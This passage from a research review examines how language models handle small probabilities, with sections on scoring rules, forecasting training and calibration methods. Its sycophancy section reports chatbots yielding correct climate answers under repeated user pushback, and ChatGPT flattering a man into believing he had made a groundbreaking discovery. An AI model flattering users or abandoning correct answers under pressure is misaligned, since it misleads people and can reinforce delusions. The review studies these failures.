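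Results on outright misinformation are mixed. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* on a test by the American broadcaster NPR and the company NewsGuard, which used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated misinformation about fake images and other false claims, even after it had published corrections. Tests that use only false stories can mislead, because a chatbot that denied everything would get a perfect score, so measuring a likelihood ratio requires true stories as well.

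### Agreeing with the user

Models can also accept claims too readily, especially when the claims come from the user. **Sycophancy** is the tendency to agree with or flatter users. It is hard to measure because a user's opinion can be evidence, so a model that changes its estimate in response may be reasoning correctly.

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by asking each question in three versions. For instance, models estimated how a negotiation would end, given part of the conversation and a new piece of evidence. The first version included no opinion, the second said that a named person believed a certain outcome would occur, and the third replaced the name with "I". Any further shift between the second and third versions counts as sycophancy. The shifts are in log-odds, and the last column shows how the total shift would change an estimate of 1%.

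| Model | Shift for a named person's opinion | Further shift for the user's opinion | 1% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 1.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 1.2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 in effect gave the user's opinion a likelihood ratio of 1.16, a modest weight for any opinion. Only the smallest model, a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama, made a large adjustment, roughly tripling the odds. All these models are small or old. The questions did not focus on unlikely events, so the 1% figures are an extrapolation.

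Atwell and colleagues also checked, much as Vitali and Banaji did, whether each model's final estimate matched what Bayes' rule gives from the model's own numbers. With no opinion in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's typical error was 20 percentage points and Claude Haiku 4.5's was 27. Adding the user's opinion changed these errors by about one point or less. Pushing an estimate up worsens it if it is already too high but improves it if it is too low, so the effects largely cancelled out. For these two models, combining their own numbers incorrectly was a far bigger problem than pleasing the user.

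Repeated pressure has a stronger effect. Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) describes an experiment from a report by UNESCO and University College London. The researchers got correct answers about climate change from fifteen models and then kept disagreeing with them. Every model eventually accepted some of the mistaken views.

Under Bayes' rule, a user who repeats an opinion without a new reason adds almost no evidence. If a model assigns the opinion a likelihood ratio of 2, it should raise a 1% estimate to 2%, however often the user repeats it. If it counted the same opinion five times, the likelihood ratio would grow to 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, and the estimate to 24%.

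This can go much further in long conversations. The journalist Richard Lawler mentions that ChatGPT told a 47-year-old Canadian man he had "discovered a novel mathematical formula" capable of taking down the internet and creating a force-field vest. When the man realised that this was a delusion, he checked with Gemini. Praise from a chatbot that flatters its users is weak evidence. If it praised 95% of real breakthroughs and 50% of worthless ideas, the likelihood ratio would be 1.9, so its praise would raise an idea's chance of being right from one in a million to only about 1 in 500,000. A proof that a computer had checked step by step would be much stronger evidence, because a false proof would almost never pass.

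### Estimation or deference

A model may repeat a false claim without judging it any more likely to be true. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, placed false facts in the prompts of small open models. Before any special training, their main model, Qwen3-8B, often based its answers on the false fact but almost always named the prompt as the source. When they used a technique that translates a model's internal activity into words, terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much more often if the prompt contained a false fact than if it contained none. The model seems to have deferred to the claim while still registering it as false. When the supposed facts concerned events after the training cutoff, the model had no knowledge to contradict them, yet even specially trained versions tended to attribute these facts to the prompt.

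Models that give way under repeated pressure are probably deferring too. The models in the climate experiment began with the correct answer, so they had the relevant knowledge, and continued disagreement gave them no new evidence about the climate. This interpretation would be more secure if the researchers had also asked for probabilities, since a model may say it agrees without changing its estimate.

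Denying recent events looks more like an estimation error than deference. When ChatGPT and Gemini 3 contradicted users who were right, they treated gaps in old records as evidence that the events had not happened and gave too little weight to what the users had told them. The search-based video checker made a similar mistake about gaps in its search results. Better estimates of how much a record would contain should reduce all these errors, and search can fill some of the gaps.

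Correcting one of these faults can make the other worse. Training a model to resist its users might stop it from endorsing imaginary discoveries but also make it less willing to believe a user who correctly says what year it is. A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* speculates that this happened to Gemini because its developers wanted it to resist people who manipulate models by describing bizarre situations. Nobody has shown this, but it would explain how a model could doubt the correct date and still accept a false detail in a question.

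## Do different training and different questions remove the errors?

Rewarding a model for forecasts that match real outcomes clearly improves its calibration. Some changes to the question also help, but others make the answers worse. However, almost none of these tests checks probabilities below 1% separately, and the usual rewards provide little incentive for accuracy in that range.

### What a wrong small probability costs

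Suppose an event has probability $q$ and a model reports $p$ instead. The expected Brier loss then rises by $(p-q)^2$, as shown earlier, and the expected log loss rises by

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

This is the expected loss from reporting $p$, which is $-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$, minus the same expression with $q$ in place of $p$. If the true probability is 0.1% and the model's estimate is 1%, the log loss rises by −0.0023 + 0.0090, or about 0.0067 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The Brier loss rises by only 0.000081.

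A Brier reward therefore penalizes this tenfold error about a thirtieth as much as saying 55% about a fair coin. A log reward penalizes it a third more than the coin error, whose penalty is 0.0050. A developer who cares about unlikely events has a good reason to prefer the log reward.

Even the log reward gives a noisy training signal for rare events. Suppose an event has a 0.1% chance of happening. In the 999 cases out of 1,000 where it doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.1% earns 0.009 more than a forecast of 1%, and in the one case where it does, it earns 2.3 less. If the training set contains 1,000 such questions, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens. The lowest forecast the model can give then earns the most reward on every question, whether the true probability is 0.1% or 0.001%.

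Developers also tend to set a floor on forecasts, because a 0% forecast gets a log score of minus infinity if the event happens. If the software treats everything below 0.1% as 0.1%, a model earns the same reward for 0.1% as for 0.001%, so training gives it no incentive to distinguish them. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a log score with a floor is not exactly proper.

Mistakes in the recorded outcomes do more damage. If a share $\eta$ of yes-or-no outcomes is wrong, the forecast that earns the best expected reward is

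$$\eta + (1-2\eta)\,q$$

If 1% of recorded outcomes are wrong, the answer that scores best for a 0.1% event is 1.1%, so training would teach a model the same elevenfold error that such mistakes cause in tests. Paleka and colleagues proved that, with the same error rate and true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a forecaster who never goes below 2% or above 98% gets a better expected log score than one who reports the true probabilities.

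### Five rewards for one model

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of reward matters in practice. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events and tested it on 965 others. One question was whether the March 2026 report would show that American consumer prices had risen at least 4% in a year. The model received news articles from before a cutoff date and wrote eight forecasts for each training question. Training then raised the probability of the forecasts that scored above the average of the eight.

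The researchers repeated this with five proper scoring rules, using the same data and settings. Besides the Brier and log scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by $\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}$, and two rules from the beta family. Beta(2,8) puts the most weight on errors at probabilities around 12.5%, and Beta(8,8) on errors at probabilities around 50%. For the errors discussed above, the second column below gives each rule's penalty for saying 1% when the truth is 0.1%, as a share of its penalty for saying 55% about a fair coin.

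| Reward | Relative cost of the tail error | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 134% | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Beta(2,8) | 8% | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Brier | 3% | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 1% | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(8,8) | almost 0 | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

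Every reward improved the model. The two that penalise the tail error most, relative to the coin error, produced the best calibration, and the one that practically ignores it produced the worst. However, these results come from only one training run per reward. When the researchers trained three models with each of the log and Brier rewards, calibration errors ranged from 0.031 to 0.063 for log and from 0.059 to 0.073 for Brier. The log reward probably gives better calibration, but the Brier reward's apparent advantage in discrimination disappeared in this comparison.

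The trained models also gave low probabilities much more often than the original did. In a statistical breakdown of the Brier scores, about 60% of the log-trained model's improvement came from removing a consistent bias, and the rest came from less random variation and better use of information. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, so the original model evidently forecast too high on average. Training can fix this kind of fault, but a model could correct much of it just by learning that most questions of this type resolve "No", which wouldn't help it distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% one.

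The test could hardly have detected such an ability. The researchers measured calibration in ten bins, so all forecasts below 10% shared one. If the model had forecast 1% on 100 of the 965 questions when the true probability was 0.1%, that would have added at most 0.09 percentage points to a calibration error of 4.3 points. The researchers also treated forecasts below 0.1% as 0.1%. Training can only favor some of the forecasts a model produces over others, so if it produced eight forecasts of 2% on the same question, all eight would receive the same reward and the model would learn nothing from them.

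Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod, which sells forecasting models. Its software generated the questions. The other two authors are Philip Tetlock and Ville Satopää, a statistician who studies forecasting.

### Other tests of training on outcomes

An earlier experiment shows that the improvement can carry over to questions from another source. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used the log reward to train Qwen3-32B on 5,120 generated questions, then tested it on 500 more of the same kind and on 293 that people had written for Metaculus.

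| Model | Brier score, generated | Calibration error, generated | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.243 | 0.173 | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Same model, median of seven forecasts | 0.248 | 0.186 | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-235B, larger and untrained | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.198 | 0.060 | 0.179 | 0.104 |

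Training roughly halved the calibration error on the Metaculus questions, and the small trained model beat one seven times its size. Taking the median of seven forecasts barely helped, which suggests that the original errors were mostly consistent rather than random. But the model forecast very poorly before training, given that always answering 50% scores 0.25. The study has the same 0.1% floor and ten bins as the later one. All its authors work for Lightning Rod. Gemini 2.5 Flash decided from later news whether each event had happened. If it got even 1% of the outcomes wrong, the reward would have favoured overestimating the chances of very unlikely events.

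*AlphaBet*, by different researchers, separates two skills: finding evidence and turning it into probabilities. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, to search old news and forecast the outcomes of 1,028 events from Polymarket. They gave the same sets of articles to the model before and after training. With the articles the untrained model had found, training reduced the Brier score from 0.702 to 0.642. (These scores add up the squared errors for several possible answers, so they are higher than the others in this section.) With the articles the trained model had found, the score fell further, to 0.628. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from better probabilities based on the same evidence.

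Ye and colleagues also found a fault in a common training method called GRPO. Like the method above, GRPO compares several forecasts for the same question, but it divides the differences in reward by the standard deviation of the rewards. When an unlikely event fails to happen, forecasts of 1% and 2% get almost the same reward, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies the difference. When the event happens, the differences are large, and the division shrinks them. As a result, the rare "Yes" outcomes have too little influence to balance the many "No" outcomes.

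The study's general formula shows how serious this could be. If a model's forecasts for a yes-or-no question cluster closely around $p$, and a small constant in the formula is negligible, the training pushes the model towards odds of

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The division would push a model that correctly estimates 10% towards 1.2%, and one that correctly estimates 1% towards 0.01%. In the experiments, models trained with the division gave probabilities that were too extreme, while those trained without it had significantly better Brier and log scores and about the same accuracy. Both of the Lightning Rod studies left the division out. This is strong evidence that some overconfidence comes from a training detail that developers can change, although Ye and colleagues did not separately measure the division's effect on unlikely events.

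Models can also learn as events unfold. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that stores a model's forecasts, waits for the outcomes and then uses them for training. Accuracy, scores and calibration improved over successive rounds for all three open models tested.

### Asking for several estimates

Changing the question takes much less work than retraining a model. One popular idea is to ask for several estimates, because the average of a person's repeated guesses is often more accurate than a single guess. Jhang tested this in an experiment whose plan was public before data collection began. Four models, with their built-in reasoning switched off, answered Bayesian problems like the one about the rare disease.

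| Request | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One probability | 5.05 |
| One probability after short arithmetic steps | 0.76 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 |
| Several estimates, each with a weight | 10.51 |

Asking for weights led the models to write worse estimates, adding 2.75 points to the error compared with asking for several estimates without weights. When Jhang ignored the weights and averaged those same estimates equally, the error changed by only 0.05 points. Short arithmetic nearly eliminated the error, because these problems have exact answers that can be calculated. Most forecasts don't, so the advantage may not carry over to them.

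The effect also depends on the model. In another part of the study, asking for five weighted estimates increased Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by about one percentage point but slightly reduced GPT-6.1 Sol's. Both models were almost exactly right when asked for one number. The lowest correct answer in that part was 8.3%, so these results don't cover unlikely events. An average error of 0.76 points would not be small for an unlikely event, since it could turn 0.1% into 0.86%.

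Two other changes to the question had mixed results. Asking four models for an answer out of 13 or 15 instead of 100 increased their average error by 7 to 12 points after the answers were converted back to percentages. On questions with exactly three possible answers, the average error fell from 8.7 to 7.4 points when a model could give any three probabilities, which were then rescaled to total 100%, instead of being told to make them total 100%. There was no clear improvement in how often the answer the model rated most likely was right.

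### Updating beliefs and combining forecasts

Forecasting systems can impose more structure than a single question does. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that searches the web in up to ten steps. At each step, the model writes down its current probability, the evidence on each side and what it still needs to find out. The system runs this whole process five times for each question and combines the results.

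Murphy tested the system on 400 questions from ForecastBench and used the leaderboard's scale, where perfect forecasts score 100. Keeping a written record of beliefs raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 3.0 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 2.0. GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.4, which could be due to chance. The two Gemini models' five forecasts for each market question also became much more alike. That may explain part of their gain, since less random variation lowers the squared error.

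However, the system cannot give a probability below 2% or above 98%, because its submission tool changes any more extreme forecast to the nearer limit. This barely lowers scores on this scale, where a forecaster who gave 2% to everything that didn't happen and 98% to everything that did would still score 98. A developer who wants a high score therefore has little reason to remove the limits. Someone who asks about a one-in-a-thousand risk would get an answer at least 20 times too high.

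The method of averaging matters more for small probabilities than for large ones. Suppose five runs give 0.01%, 0.03%, 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%. Their ordinary average is 0.29%, mostly because of the highest forecast, while averaging them in log-odds gives about 0.1%. Murphy found a small advantage for log-odds on ordinary questions. Averaging in log-odds makes sense if the forecasts differ because of random errors in log-odds, but the ordinary average is correct if they reflect different possibilities about the world, as with the earlier dam that might have a hidden defect. The dam's true risk is 0.11%, but a weighted average in log-odds gives 0.011%.

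In another approach, a model assesses the evidence and a fixed calculation combines the assessments. In *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the model sees one piece of evidence at a time and rates how strongly it supports each possible answer. Software converts these ratings into likelihoods and applies Bayes' rule to a separate starting probability. The method is also designed to avoid counting several reports from one source as independent evidence. With the same evidence, it did better on most measures than having the model read everything and write a forecast. Murphy, by contrast, found that explicit Bayesian updating with likelihoods from a model was less accurate than letting the model revise its own probability. The two systems and sets of questions differ, so it is unclear which finding is more general.

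An explicit starting probability should be especially useful for unlikely events. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises 0.1% to 1%, while a model that started from 50% instead of the base rate would reach 91%. But when *LEAP* forecasts a number with a known history, it guards against misread figures by discarding any evidence that points to a value more than four standard deviations from the starting average. This could also discard a correct report that a river had reached an unprecedented height, which is the same mistake as dismissing a news story because it is surprising.

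### Correcting forecasts afterwards

Developers can also leave a model alone and adjust its forecasts using its past record. The simplest common method, **Platt scaling**, stretches or shrinks the log-odds and shifts them up or down:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

Suppose the events a model gave an 80% chance happened 70% of the time, and those it gave a 20% chance happened 30% of the time. Setting $a = 0.61$ and $b = 0$ corrects both. The same formula turns a forecast of 0.1% into 1.4%. We can't tell from the 20% and 80% forecasts whether the model is equally overconfident in the tail. If it is, the correction is an improvement, but if 0.1% was right, the corrected forecast is 14 times too high.

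More flexible methods avoid this extrapolation but need more data. **Histogram binning** replaces each forecast with the fraction of events that happened when the model gave similar forecasts in the past. **Isotonic regression** lets the correction vary along the scale but never moves a higher forecast below a lower one. If a model has given 300 events a probability of about 0.1% and none has happened, both methods would normally change its next such forecast to 0%, although by the rule of three those 300 cases are compatible with a true rate of up to 1%. If an event given 0% then happened, the log score would be minus infinity.

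Human forecasts can supply some of the missing information. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to read a question and another model's forecast and produce a corrected one. They trained it on 7,824 resolved questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, along with the spread of people's forecasts or market prices for each. On 1,614 later questions, its forecasts were generally better calibrated than those corrected by standard methods, and better at separating events that happened from those that didn't. It also improved the forecasts of models already trained for forecasting.

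In principle, such a system could learn from people that one event is much less likely than another, even if neither happens. But the Metaculus data that Dai and colleagues used sort people's forecasts into 100 bins, so a forecast of 0.9% looks the same as one of 0.1%. Finer records of human forecasts would help only if people can tell such small probabilities apart. Their answers about extinction suggest that the question's format may matter more.

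Simple corrections may also help stronger models less. Murphy found small gains from Platt scaling for Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, but no clear overall gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Any correction learned from past forecasts may fail when the questions change. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists calibration under such changes as a task for future research.

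### Training and testing in the tail

So far, training on outcomes has improved average calibration on news questions, where outcomes are often uncertain, and arithmetic steps have improved answers to problems that state all the numbers. Nobody seems to have shown that either makes a model's stated probabilities more accurate between 0.01% and 1% for real events. The floors, bins and choice of questions would have hidden success as well as failure, so this gap is not evidence of a permanent obstacle.

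Researchers have already tried to directly improve how other kinds of forecasting model handle rare or extreme events. Wessel and colleagues used a penalty for errors about extreme winds. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) mentions a model for forecasting rare events that has an additional output based on an extreme-value formula. Language models could receive similar training, but they would need many more examples of unlikely events than current question sets provide.

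Events with well-measured rates could supply them. If records from a million patients put the rate of a side effect at 0.1%, a developer doesn't have to reward a model according to whether one patient has it. The reward can use the rate itself:

$$\text{reward} = q\ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

A forecast of 1% would then score 0.0067 lower than a forecast of 0.1% every time, instead of slightly lower in 999 cases out of 1,000 and much higher in the other. The rates would have to be newly calculated from raw data, as in *OpenEstimate*, because the model might otherwise memorise published figures.

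The same approach would make testing much easier. Researchers could compare the model's answers with measured rates in log-odds, and a few hundred varied questions would be enough to show whether it regularly confused 0.1% with 1%. The most informative questions would be about subjects absent from the training, such as equipment failures for a model trained on side effects. Success on those questions would show that a model can learn to judge small probabilities in general, but it wouldn't prove that the model could do so for a new kind of pandemic, which has no measured rate to learn from or check against.
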